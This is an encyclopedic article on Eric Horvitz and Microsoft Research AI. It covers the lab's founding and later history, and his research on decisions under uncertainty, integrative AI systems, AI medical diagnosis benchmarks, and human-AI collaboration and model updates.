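# Eric Horvitz and the research agenda of Microsoft Research AI

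## The lab, its founding director and his move to Chief Scientific Officer

Microsoft Research AI (MSR AI) was a laboratory inside Microsoft Research, the company's research arm, announced on 12 July 2017. It started with about one hundred people under Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist with a medical degree who also ran most of Microsoft's other research labs. Its purpose was to reunite branches of artificial intelligence that had grown apart, such as vision, language and planning, and to build systems from them that could handle a wider range of tasks and work well with people. Horvitz had already worked on these questions for decades. In March 2020 he stopped running labs and became Microsoft's first Chief Scientific Officer.

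### Horvitz's training and the problem he worked on

Horvitz earned an undergraduate degree in biophysics at Binghamton University, then spent a summer at Mount Sinai hospital in Manhattan recording electrical signals from neurons in a mouse brain. He lost faith in that approach during his first year of medical school at Stanford. He told Quartz in 2017 that pushing electrodes into a brain was like sticking a wire into one chip on a circuit board and trying to infer the operating system. He turned to building reasoning machines instead. His Microsoft biography lists an M.D. and a Ph.D. from Stanford.

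One of his early programs was for trauma surgeons, who need to know quickly whether a patient is in respiratory distress or in respiratory failure. A program like that has to recommend something before anyone is certain, and the usual standard for such a choice is expected utility: the value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability and added up. In symbols, for an action a with possible outcomes o,

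EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if one takes the action and U(o) is how good the outcome is. The best action is the one with the highest total.

As an invented example, suppose the program estimates a 30% chance of respiratory failure and a 70% chance of mere distress, and scores outcomes from 0 to 1. Inserting a breathing tube immediately scores 0.9 if the patient is in failure and 0.8 if not, since the procedure has risks. Waiting scores 0.2 in failure and 1.0 in distress. The tube has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.83, and waiting has 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76. The program should recommend the tube, even though failure is less likely than distress.

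The formula ignores the time the calculation takes. That time was significant on the computers Horvitz had as a student, and a patient could get worse while the machine worked. So the program also had to judge whether it could reach a good answer in the time left. His 1990 Stanford thesis, in the passage Quartz reproduced, set out a model for determining "how best to solve a problem under bounded computational resources". Quartz called this a kind of self-awareness, which is a generous description of a program that reasons about how much reasoning to do.

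A second difficulty, which became the theme of much of Horvitz's later work, is that the formula sums only over outcomes that somebody has written down. This works in a board game, where the rules fix everything that can happen. Horvitz uses the phrase "open world" for real settings, which contain situations that a system's designers did not foresee and its training data did not cover. He gave an example in a July 2017 talk, according to M+E Connections' *Microsoft Research Director*. He had bought a Tesla and was trying out Autopilot, its driver-assistance feature. He found that the system could detect when it was not confident enough to go on. It seemed very reliable with his family in the car, until the car turned into oncoming traffic without any signal. TU Wien's speaker page, *Eric Horvitz*, describes the uncertainties of the open world as central to his research.

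### How Microsoft set up the lab

Horvitz joined Microsoft as a researcher in 1993 and became deputy managing director of Microsoft Research in 2010. On 29 September 2016, Microsoft (2016) announced an AI and Research Group, which MSR AI later became part of. Its head was Harry Shum, a computer vision specialist who had held senior posts in Microsoft Research and the Bing search engine. The group combined the research labs with more than 5,000 computer scientists and engineers working on AI products, including the teams behind Bing and the voice assistant Cortana. Shum described his job as making Microsoft Research "even more of a value-creation engine", so the labs were under some pressure to be useful from the start.

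Horvitz stepped in as Director of Microsoft Research Labs the following spring, when Jeannette Wing, the corporate vice president who had led Microsoft Research, left to run Columbia University's Data Science Institute. Wright (2017) reported the appointment on 2 May 2017 in *Eric Horvitz, Former CCC Council Member, is New Head of Research*. According to GeekWire, the role covered the labs in Redmond, Cambridge (Massachusetts), New York, Bangalore and Cambridge (England). Reports often describe these as the labs "outside Asia", a phrase that excludes Microsoft Research Asia but not the Bangalore lab. Microsoft Research Asia was a separate organisation that then answered to Peter Lee, another Microsoft research executive. Shum was senior to both Horvitz and Lee.

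Quartz mentioned a plan for a dedicated AI initiative in Redmond in a profile published the day after the appointment. Shum made it public ten weeks later in London, at an event held partly to mark the twentieth anniversary of Microsoft's lab in Cambridge, England. In its announcement, Microsoft called MSR AI "a research and incubation hub" and said it was talking about the lab publicly for the first time, so the lab may have started earlier inside the company. The same day, Microsoft also announced Aether, its advisory committee on AI and ethics, with Horvitz as chair.

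Horvitz seems not to have had a separate title at the new lab. He signed his own account of the launch, *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences* (Horvitz, 2017), as "Technical Fellow and Managing Director, Microsoft". Bloomberg, in a story that TechCentral carried, identified him by his wider post, director of Microsoft Research Labs. Research Live (2017), a trade news site, did write that the lab would be "led by Eric Horvitz". "Founding director" is therefore a fair description of what he did, but neither he nor Microsoft used it as a title in July 2017.

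Who ran the lab from day to day is harder to establish. Horvitz also oversaw five other labs in three countries and may well have left routine management to someone else, but none of the July 2017 accounts names such a person. The schedule for MSR AI's September 2019 workshop for doctoral students and postdocs doesn't settle the question either. Microsoft (2019) listed Horvitz for the opening, and he was the only person with a slot that could have been for the lab as a whole. Three researchers then described particular parts of the lab: Jianfeng Gao covered deep learning, Paul Bennett information and data sciences, and Ahmed Awadallah language and information technologies.

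### Size, staff and aims

The lab started small by Microsoft's standards. Horvitz said it had "about one hundred folks"; Darrow (2017), in *Microsoft Debuts AI Unit to Take on Tricky Questions*, gave the same figure, and Bloomberg reported "more than 100". MSR AI was therefore a little over 1% of the AI and Research Group, which had by then grown to roughly 7,500 people. BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Chases General AI with New Research Group* (2017) counted 15 groups within the lab, working on subjects that included deep learning, conversational systems, machine teaching, optimisation and natural language processing. The lab's website listed 13 current projects, as varied as aerial informatics, biomedical text and "immersive rooms".

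That is an average of fewer than seven people per group. Horvitz also told Bloomberg that the lab had "existing researchers" and would hire more, so Microsoft seems to have formed MSR AI largely by regrouping teams it already had. It planned to recruit computer scientists and experts in fields such as cognitive psychology. Horvitz also said the lab would work with the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which studies human and machine intelligence together. Both plans fit one of the company's stated goals, to study the principles of human intellect and use them to build more flexible AI.

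The regrouping was meant to reunite a field that had split into specialties. Horvitz told Bloomberg that AI "has undergone a tremendous amount of centrifugal force over the years," with specialists in computer vision and language rarely talking to each other. In the company's announcement, Shum likewise named reuniting machine learning, perception and language processing as a core goal. His example was machine reading, in which a program finds the information a doctor needs among thousands of documents. That takes both language processing and deep learning, and Microsoft was then leading a competition in it.

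Horvitz's goal for the lab was somewhat more ambitious than Shum's. Bloomberg reported that Horvitz wanted a single system that could plan a drive across a city, cut a person's tax bill and understand sarcasm. Shum wrote about tools that would combine functions such as recognising faces and words, then add some common sense and an ability to carry knowledge from one task to another. He also wanted the lab to bring AI advances into products faster. Reporters mostly repeated the more ambitious version and compared MSR AI with DeepMind, Google's research company in London. Neither Shum's announcement nor Horvitz's post gave a milestone or a date, which makes it hard to judge the lab against either version.

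Horvitz was more specific on 17 July 2017, when he opened the Faculty Summit, a meeting in Redmond between Microsoft's researchers and academic colleagues. M+E Connections reported that he named three key aspirations "for AI development":

- reaching more general intelligence
- mastering collaboration between people and AI
- leading with insights on AI, people and society

As worded, they were goals for AI as a whole. But in his own post about the same morning, Horvitz wrote that he had paused before his main talk to describe MSR AI, and that the lab's aspirations included a deeper understanding of methods for more general AI and methods for "augmenting human cognition and amplifying human ingenuity". By his account, then, the lab's goals included general intelligence and, in slightly different words, human-AI collaboration.

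There is less evidence that the aspiration about society was originally about MSR AI. Horvitz left it out when he listed the lab's aspirations, though he did not present the list as complete. Elsewhere in the post he described research on AI's social effects as something Microsoft was doing generally, and in May he had told Quartz that he wanted Microsoft Research as a whole to study them. Still, "leading with insights" makes more sense as a new lab's promise than as a hope for an entire field. Most likely, all three aspirations came from his description of MSR AI and the reporter applied them to the whole field.

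### The change of March 2020

Horvitz held both jobs for less than three years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff in an internal letter that Shum, Horvitz's superior, was leaving. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, took over Shum's role the same day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI and Research chief Harry Shum leaving company*. Shum left in February 2020. In March, Microsoft promoted Horvitz to the new post of Chief Scientific Officer and put Peter Lee in charge of Microsoft Research, GeekWire reported.

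Horvitz wrote on LinkedIn that he would provide "cross-company leadership on advances and trends related to scientific matters" and on issues arising where science, technology and society meet. He looked forward to shaping the company's investments and its understanding of how its current plans related to coming trends "and potential surprises". Bekker (2020), in *Former Microsoft Research Director Becomes Its First Chief Scientific Officer*, wrote that Horvitz's office would cover the principles, applications and directions of AI, as well as biology, medical informatics, physics, sustainability, economics and the social and behavioural sciences.

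This was a wider job than running labs, and a different kind of job. As director, Horvitz had research groups under him. The remit he described as Chief Scientific Officer was one of leadership and influence across the company, and he mentioned no labs in it. Responsibility for Microsoft Research passed to Lee, who had come to Microsoft in 2010 after 22 years at Carnegie Mellon University. Lee kept his existing position as head of Microsoft Healthcare and also took on several teams that turned research into new businesses. (In 2026 GeekWire dated Lee's leadership of Microsoft Research to September 2022. The reports written in March 2020 are the better evidence, and the later date may belong to some change in his title.)

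### What became of MSR AI

At the September 2019 workshop, six months before Horvitz changed jobs, the lab's researchers and their colleagues spoke on subjects from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to design guidelines for human-AI interaction. The programme still included the lab's founding idea of joining separate skills. Sean Andrist's talk, "Foundations for Situated Integrative AI", was about machines, such as direction-giving robots, that have to follow what the people around them are doing.

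The later record does not show when MSR AI ended or whether Microsoft formally closed it. Horvitz's official biography lists the labs he oversaw before 2020, now including Montreal, but omits MSR AI. Microsoft's web page for the Adaptive Systems and Interaction Group, of which Horvitz is a member, places the group under the Redmond lab. MSR AI's groups may have returned to that lab at some point, but MSR AI was always based in Redmond, so the listing might reflect an arrangement that never changed.

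The nearest thing to a successor is AI Frontiers, a lab within Microsoft Research that Microsoft (2024) dates to October 2023. Its director is Ece Kamar, who is listed with Horvitz on the Adaptive Systems and Interaction page. Three speakers from the 2019 workshop, Saleema Amershi, Ahmed Awadallah and Adam Fourney, work there. Research on human-AI interaction also connects the two labs. Amershi gave the 2019 talk on guidelines for such interaction, and Microsoft says its Human-AI eXperiences team, which works on collaboration between people and AI, is now part of AI Frontiers.

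This is good evidence that people and interests carried over, but it doesn't show that one lab turned into the other. Four years separate the workshop from the founding of AI Frontiers, and Microsoft mentions no predecessor in its account of that founding. The newer lab also has a different focus. It works on small language models and on agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, though two of its declared concerns, reliability in real conditions and agents that collaborate with people, would have fit MSR AI's agenda.

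The leadership above AI Frontiers has changed again. In March 2026 Lee became president of Microsoft Science, a new post, and Igor Tsyganskiy became executive vice president of Microsoft Research while remaining the company's global chief information security officer. Lee's exit from Microsoft that autumn therefore did not leave the research labs without a leader. Stiffler reported the exit on 1 October (*Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, 2026), and Herrera later reported that Lee would advise the Mercedes F1 team on AI (*Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, 2026). Below Tsyganskiy, Burger is managing director of the worldwide core research labs, which have more than 700 researchers and engineers, according to Microsoft's *Doug Burger* page. Cheng is managing director for the Americas, which includes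 the Redmond lab, according to Microsoft's *Lili Cheng* page.

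## Combining AI skills and deciding under uncertainty

The oldest idea Horvitz brought to MSR AI is the one behind his trauma program, which had to decide when to stop calculating and give an answer. Choosing when to stop is a problem of bounded rationality, which means acting as well as possible when time, data and computing power are limited.

### Thinking longer or acting now

Suppose the program is choosing between two diagnoses. The right treatment scores 1 if it starts immediately, and the wrong one scores 0. Based on its computation so far, the program would choose correctly with probability 0.6, so acting now has an expected utility of 0.6. Ten more seconds of computing would raise that probability to 0.8, but the patient would deteriorate in the meantime, making even the right treatment less effective. If the delay reduces the treatment's value by 10%, waiting has an expected utility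 of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the program should keep computing. If the delay reduces it by 40%, waiting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the program should act now. The break-even reduction is 25%, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

The value of information rests on the same comparison. It is how much one expects a decision to improve by first gathering more data, minus the cost of gathering it. Here the program only computes further with the data it has, so Horvitz used the term "expected value of computation". This value is +0.12 when the loss is 10% and −0.12 when the loss is 40%. Data or computing that could not change the decision is worth nothing.

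*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) describes Protos, a program that reasoned this way about medical emergencies. The paper was written in about 1991, and 2013 is the date of the online copy. Protos used a belief network, a diagram of how diseases and findings affect one another's probabilities. Computing an exact answer from a large network can take a long time, so Protos computed upper and lower limits on the probability of a disease and narrowed the gap step by step. After each step, it estimated whether another would be worth the delay.

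What matters is where those limits lie relative to a threshold. In the earlier example of the breathing tube, inserting the tube and waiting are equally good when the probability of respiratory failure, p, satisfies

0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.2p + 1.0(1 − p),

which gives p ≈ 0.22. Once the program knows that p is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5, it can stop, because every value in that range favours the tube. With limits of 0.1 and 0.5, it might be worth going on. But the threshold moves while the program computes. If delay lowers the tube's score in failure from 0.9 to 0.6, and the other scores stay the same, the threshold rises to about 0.33. A probability of 0.3 would have justified the tube at the start and no longer does.

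In one case that Horvitz and Rutledge worked through, the patient had either congestive heart failure or a dangerously low blood volume. The two conditions look alike, but doctors treat heart failure by removing fluid and low blood volume by adding it, and the wrong choice can kill. Protos computed for 115 seconds and recommended treating heart failure. The researchers then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which made the value of that treatment decay eight times as fast, and Protos gave the same recommendation after 30 seconds. A 115-second delay reduced the treatment's value by about 11% at the original rate and would have reduced it by about 60% at the faster rate.

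These were simplified cases, and other methods could already solve the same networks exactly in less time, so Protos demonstrated a principle more than it met a need. It also looked only one step ahead, and Horvitz and Rutledge found situations in which every further step seemed worthwhile while the patient's prospects kept falling. Protos also relied on figures that are available for few real decisions. Horvitz and Rutledge measured the harm from delay in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death, and Rutledge, an emergency physician, provided the medical judgement himself.

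### Many skills in one system

Integrative intelligence means building one system out of abilities that researchers usually study apart, such as vision, speech, dialogue and planning. Such a system must constantly make the same choice as the trauma program, because each part's results are uncertain, running every part all the time takes computing power, and people nearby will not wait for it to finish.

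In *Connections*, a lecture on two decades of his work, Horvitz (2015) described a 2003 system that had to work out what was happening in an office, such as a phone call, a presentation or nobody being there. It could analyse video, classify sounds, locate their sources or monitor the keyboard and mouse. It calculated the expected value of information to choose which of these to switch on at each moment.

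The Assistant was a more ambitious attempt. According to *Situated Interaction* (2019), it stood outside Horvitz's office in Redmond for several years and handled some of an administrative assistant's work, such as arranging meetings with him and telling him what he had missed. Microsoft researcher Dan Bohus led the project with Horvitz. It ended when Horvitz became director of Microsoft's research labs and moved to another office, so it predates MSR AI.

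The Situated Interaction project, which produced the Assistant, used a wide-angle camera and microphones to detect and track visitors and recognise their speech. Its software then estimated what each person was paying attention to, whom they were addressing and whether they wanted to speak, since two people at the door might only be talking to each other. The software could also suspend one conversation to deal with somebody who had just arrived.

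The Assistant then had to decide when to speak. If it answered too early, it would talk over the visitor, but waiting to be sure would leave an awkward silence in which the visitor might start speaking again. The trauma problem involves the same trade-off with higher stakes, since gathering more information improves the estimate but takes time. When the Assistant was unsure, it could show this in its words and gestures.

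The Assistant drew its answers from several older systems, each originally a separate research project. Coordinate predicted when Horvitz would be back and which meetings he was likely to skip, so that other people could tentatively schedule time with him. BusyBody estimated how disruptive it would be to interrupt him. Jogger predicted what someone was likely to forget, and Priorities ranked unread emails by the harm of leaving them unread. The Assistant worked in a real corridor with real visitors, which made it a more meaningful test than a staged demonstration. But it served one man and could use his calendar, email and location, so it is weak evidence that the approach would work for strangers in an unfamiliar place.

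Building systems of this kind also took a lot of engineering work, which *Accelerating the Development of Multimodal, Integrative-AI Systems with Platform for Situated Intelligence* (Andrist and Bohus, 2020) gave as a reason for creating the Platform, an open-source software framework. Cameras and microphones produce separate streams of data, and to identify a speaker, a program has to match a sound to the face that was moving at that moment. *Platform for Situated Intelligence* (Bohus, Andrist, Horvitz and colleagues, 2021) described infrastructure for combining such streams, tools for visualising and debugging them, and a collection of ready-made components. Andrist had spoken about situated integrative AI at MSR AI's 2019 workshop, so the Platform is probably the closest to a direct product of the lab's founding aim, although both papers appeared after Horvitz had stopped running labs.

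### Repairs that make the whole worse

Good debugging tools can show an engineer what each part of a system is doing without showing which part to repair. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), by Nushi, Kamar and colleagues including Horvitz, addressed that problem eight months before Microsoft announced MSR AI. Its example was a program that captioned images in three stages. A visual detector listed words for what was in the image, from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model turned those words into 500 likely sentences without access to the image. A reranker then compared the sentences with the image and picked one.

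One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had proposed the word with a low score, the language model had put it into an implausible sentence, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. All three contributed to the error, and there is no clear way to determine how much each contributed. In another image, the detector wrongly listed a computer, but removing the word made the caption worse because the language model rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as improbable and produced a sentence about a person instead.

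To find out which repair would help most, the researchers used people to simulate better components. For each of 1,000 images, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, corrected the output of one component. The researchers then fed the corrections back into the program and asked workers to rate the resulting captions.

| Component that workers corrected | Images with a satisfactory caption |
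|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The program's designers had wrongly assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. Some corrections even did slight harm. When workers fixed only the activities in the detector's word lists, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but Nushi and colleagues attributed it to the language model, which might produce something like "A woman holding an office" even when given a correct activity.

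The average results are less alarming than the examples. The three repairs add a total of 27.5 percentage points when made separately and 29.1 when made together, so on average they were slightly more effective in combination. The human corrections also simulate a nearly perfect component, which may be impossible to build. Still, if the designers had followed their guess, they would have worked on the wrong part.

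### What large models changed

Horvitz helped document the development that did most to undercut the approach of building AI by combining separately engineered skills. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, described early experiments with GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. The paper reported that this single model could handle difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology. GPT-4 had acquired these skills in training, without anyone engineering a separate module for each subject.

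This is a strong case against engineered integration. A model that learns about images and language together does not need a reranker to make up for handling them separately. Large models also removed an obstacle that had held back medical programs like Horvitz's. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) recalled in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that the earlier programs could diagnose at an expert's level in some fields, but needed experts to supply detailed probabilities linking findings to diseases. A language model learns much of that knowledge from text. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarised a study in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians at diagnostic reasoning, including on real emergency cases.

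The change to a single network had a drawback, because the repair method that Nushi and colleagues developed needs components whose outputs people can read and correct. A single network produces no intermediate word list to correct.

One argument for the older agenda is that knowing a lot of medicine does not determine when to ask another question, order a test or stop. A 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, as reported by M3 Global Research, found that language models settled on a diagnosis too early when several were still possible. If that is a general weakness, the question Horvitz worked on at Stanford is still open, even though the tools he built for it are obsolete.

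### Sequential diagnosis as a test

The 2025 study by Nori and colleagues is the best evidence on this reply. It came from Microsoft AI, a different part of the company from MSR AI, and Horvitz was the last of its 15 authors. He had worked on the same problem for decades. In 2010 he and Bohus demonstrated a medical kiosk that talked with a mother and her young son, and chose each question by how much the answer would reveal about the possible diagnoses.

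The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If either orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was unhelpful. Another model grades the diagnosis, and the software adds up the cost at $300 per visit plus US hospital prices for the tests.

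Their own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work for errors. The table gives results with o3, a model from OpenAI.

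| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians' score is the hardest to interpret. All 21 were generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models or other online medical sources, mainly because the published cases are online. In practice, doctors can look things up and would refer many of these patients to specialists. The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on those cases than on the full set.

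The comparison between o3 and MAI-DxO matters more to the dispute about integration. The single panel was slightly more accurate than o3, though the difference was not statistically significant, and it cost much less. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 pursued a theory about antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything and got the diagnosis right for $795. Nori and colleagues wrote that the unaided model "seemed to lack a theory of information value", which is almost exactly Horvitz's old subject.

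That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The researchers told the unaided models to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but did not mention cost. The savings therefore show that o3 did not keep costs down without being asked, but it remains unclear how well it would have done if told to.

A newer version of the study, which used GPT-5 for its main results, appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. It addressed one of the objections about the physicians by letting them use textbooks and online references. They scored 36% with these and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). MAI-DxO scored 83.2% and GPT-5 alone scored 78.9%, according to Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026), so the panel added only about four points and the model accounted for nearly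 all of the lead over the physicians. On a second set of 325 emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%. Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) noted that the panel's contribution was limited in emergencies.

Cost again depended on the settings. Without a budget, MAI-DxO spent $5,431 a case, more than the physicians' $4,725, so Antipov was right to warn against concluding that AI always chooses the cheaper route. With a strict budget, it spent $1,303 a case and still reached 79.6% accuracy, which shows that a system may lose little accuracy when it has to consider whether the next test is worth the money.

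On this evidence, the claim that large models overtook engineered integration is mostly right. The Assistant joined separately built programs for vision, speech and prediction. MAI-DxO's five doctors are five sets of instructions to one model, which weighs diagnoses and tests without the explicit network and utilities that Protos used. The older agenda's account of how to use knowledge survives. In that account, a system compares explanations, looks for the observation that would distinguish them, and stops when another observation would not be worthwhile. Future models may learn to do this in training as well.

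Every patient in the 304 journal cases was ill, so the cases do not test the hardest stopping decision, which is when to stop testing a healthy person. They cannot be used to measure how often MAI-DxO would order needless tests for such a person or diagnose a disease that was not there. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. EconoTimes reported that the company had not given a start date as of late October 2026.

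## Designing AI to work with people and to fail less

Protos, the emergency medicine program, had to act without being sure what was wrong with the patient. Software that works with a person also has to act without being sure what they want, and it can do harm by helping at the wrong moment. Horvitz (1999) applied expected utility to this problem in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In mixed-initiative interaction, a person and a machine work together, and either may take the next step.

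### When to act, ask or wait

In the late 1990s, some interface researchers wanted to build software agents that watched what people did and acted for them, while others preferred to improve the tools that people operate themselves. Horvitz wanted to combine the two approaches, and he used a program called LookOut to show how.

LookOut was an add-on to Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule a meeting. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

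The best choice depends on p and on how good each outcome would be. Here is an invented set of scores, from 0 to 1:

| What LookOut does | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Asks first | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Leave asking aside for a moment. If the user wants the calendar, opening it gains b = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 over doing nothing. If the user doesn't want it, opening it loses c = 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Acting is therefore better than doing nothing when

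p × b > (1 − p) × c,

which rearranges to p > p\*, where p\* = c / (b + c). Here p\* is 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57. Even odds are not enough, because an unwanted calendar does more harm than a wanted one does good.

The threshold changes with the circumstances. An unwanted window is worse for someone concentrating on another task. If its score drops from 0.2 to 0, c becomes 1.0 and p\* rises to about 0.63. A larger screen lowers the threshold because the window covers less of the user's work.

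Asking is a third option, and in the table it is worth 0.8 whatever the user wants. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 1 − 0.6p, which is above 0.8 only when p is below 0.33. Opening the calendar has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.8p, which is above 0.8 only when p is above 0.75. LookOut should therefore ask when p is between 0.33 and 0.75. But if the user is so busy that asking is worth less than about 0.66, it is never the best choice, and the single threshold of 0.57 applies again.

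Much of the remaining design limited the damage from wrong guesses. When LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week instead. If the user ignored a question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with longer messages before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer to offer it. He reported no test of whether LookOut helped people schedule meetings faster or more accurately. The paper makes a good argument for a way of designing software but gives little evidence about how well LookOut worked.

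### Guidelines for products that make mistakes

Horvitz and his colleagues returned to these principles while he was running MSR AI. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 design recommendations from research papers, articles and industry into 18 guidelines, eight of which correspond to principles in the 1999 paper. For example, a product should make clear what it can do and how well, and people should be able to dismiss or correct it easily when it is wrong.

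The researchers then asked 49 design practitioners to try the guidelines on 20 popular products, including navigation apps, music recommenders and voice assistants. Each participant checked one feature for places where it followed or broke each guideline. They found 313 applications of the guidelines and 277 violations, and in 106 cases they judged that a guideline did not apply. Missing or inadequate explanations were among the most common violations. For instance, one navigation app called its suggested route the best without giving the criteria.

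Social bias was harder to spot. One participant saw nothing in a voice assistant that could reinforce a bias, but another noticed that the same product's default voice was female, which fitted the stereotype of a female secretary.

Participants found examples of nearly every guideline in every type of product, so the guidelines are widely relevant. The counts don't measure how often products go wrong, because the researchers had asked people to look for violations. The study also didn't measure whether users do better with products that follow the guidelines. Microsoft has nonetheless put them to practical use through its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page, which offers examples, design patterns and a workbook for planning products.

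### When a better model makes a worse team

One of the 18 guidelines is to update and adapt cautiously. Bansal, Nushi, Horvitz and colleagues (2019) gave a reason for this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. In the workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), they imagined a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Because the doctor doesn't know this, she may make worse decisions with the more accurate version.

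The researchers tested the idea with a game. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 150 objects, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. A worker who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A worker could also have the correct answer computed without Marvin, but this earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its recommendations also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn the pattern in Marvin's mistakes, such as always being wrong about blue squares.

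Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. If it now made mistakes only on small blue squares, where workers already distrusted it, their scores improved. If the update introduced a new kind of mistake, workers scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin.

The payments explain why. A worker who knows exactly when Marvin fails earns an average of 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object before the update. A worker who always accepts earns nothing before the update and 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent after it. Knowing the pattern was therefore worth about three times as much as the extra accuracy. The researchers set a high penalty for mistakes to imitate high-stakes work, and a lower penalty would make the difference smaller.

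Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible real updates are. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The lowest score was 40%, for a simple model predicting hospital deaths, even though the second model was better overall. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than most updates, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem in practice.

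Their remedy was to change what the new model minimises in training:

L_c = L + λ × D.

L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right, and λ sets the weight of that extra penalty. The researchers could increase compatibility up to a point with little loss of accuracy. Beyond that point, they had to trade one for the other.

### Training a model around its partner's weaknesses

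A compatible update preserves what a person has learned about a model. Complementarity is a more ambitious goal. It means designing an AI system to be strong where its human partner is weak, so that the pair does better than either alone. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar tried to build complementarity into training in *Learning to Complement Humans*, which appeared in May 2020, two months after Horvitz changed jobs.

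Wilder and colleagues trained a model together with the rule for when it should consult a person. Engineers would normally train the model first, to be as accurate as possible by itself, and add the rule afterward. For each case, the system could answer alone or see a person's answer and incur a fixed penalty. One version made this choice by calculating the value of information. Training rewarded the combined performance of the model and the person, so the model's errors on cases it would hand over mattered little, and training could focus on the rest.

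The researchers tried this on two tasks. In the first, the system sorted galaxies into five classes and could consult one volunteer's answer. The consensus of more than 30 volunteers counted as the correct answer. In the second, the system looked for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The human answers came from pathologists working under realistic time pressure, and the answers of an expert with unlimited time counted as correct.

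On the cancer task, more than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the images. A model trained in the usual way had a 29% error rate in that group, while the jointly trained model made no errors. It did worse on another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. This is complementarity as Horvitz meant it, but the overall gain was small, with errors and consulting costs together falling by 2%.

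Joint training helped the simplest models most. With the value-of-information method, it cut the combined loss on the galaxy task by an average of 39% for one-layer networks and 9% for two-layer networks. On the cancer task, the average reductions were about 5% and at most 2%, respectively. There were only 127 cancer images, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The experiments also used recorded answers, so they did not test how people react when a model repeatedly hands them the cases that are hard for it.

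### Finding confident mistakes

These methods rely on a system estimating fairly well when it might be wrong. LookOut asks a question when p is middling, and the model that Wilder and colleagues trained consults a person when it predicts a benefit, so neither will ask for help if it is confident but mistaken.

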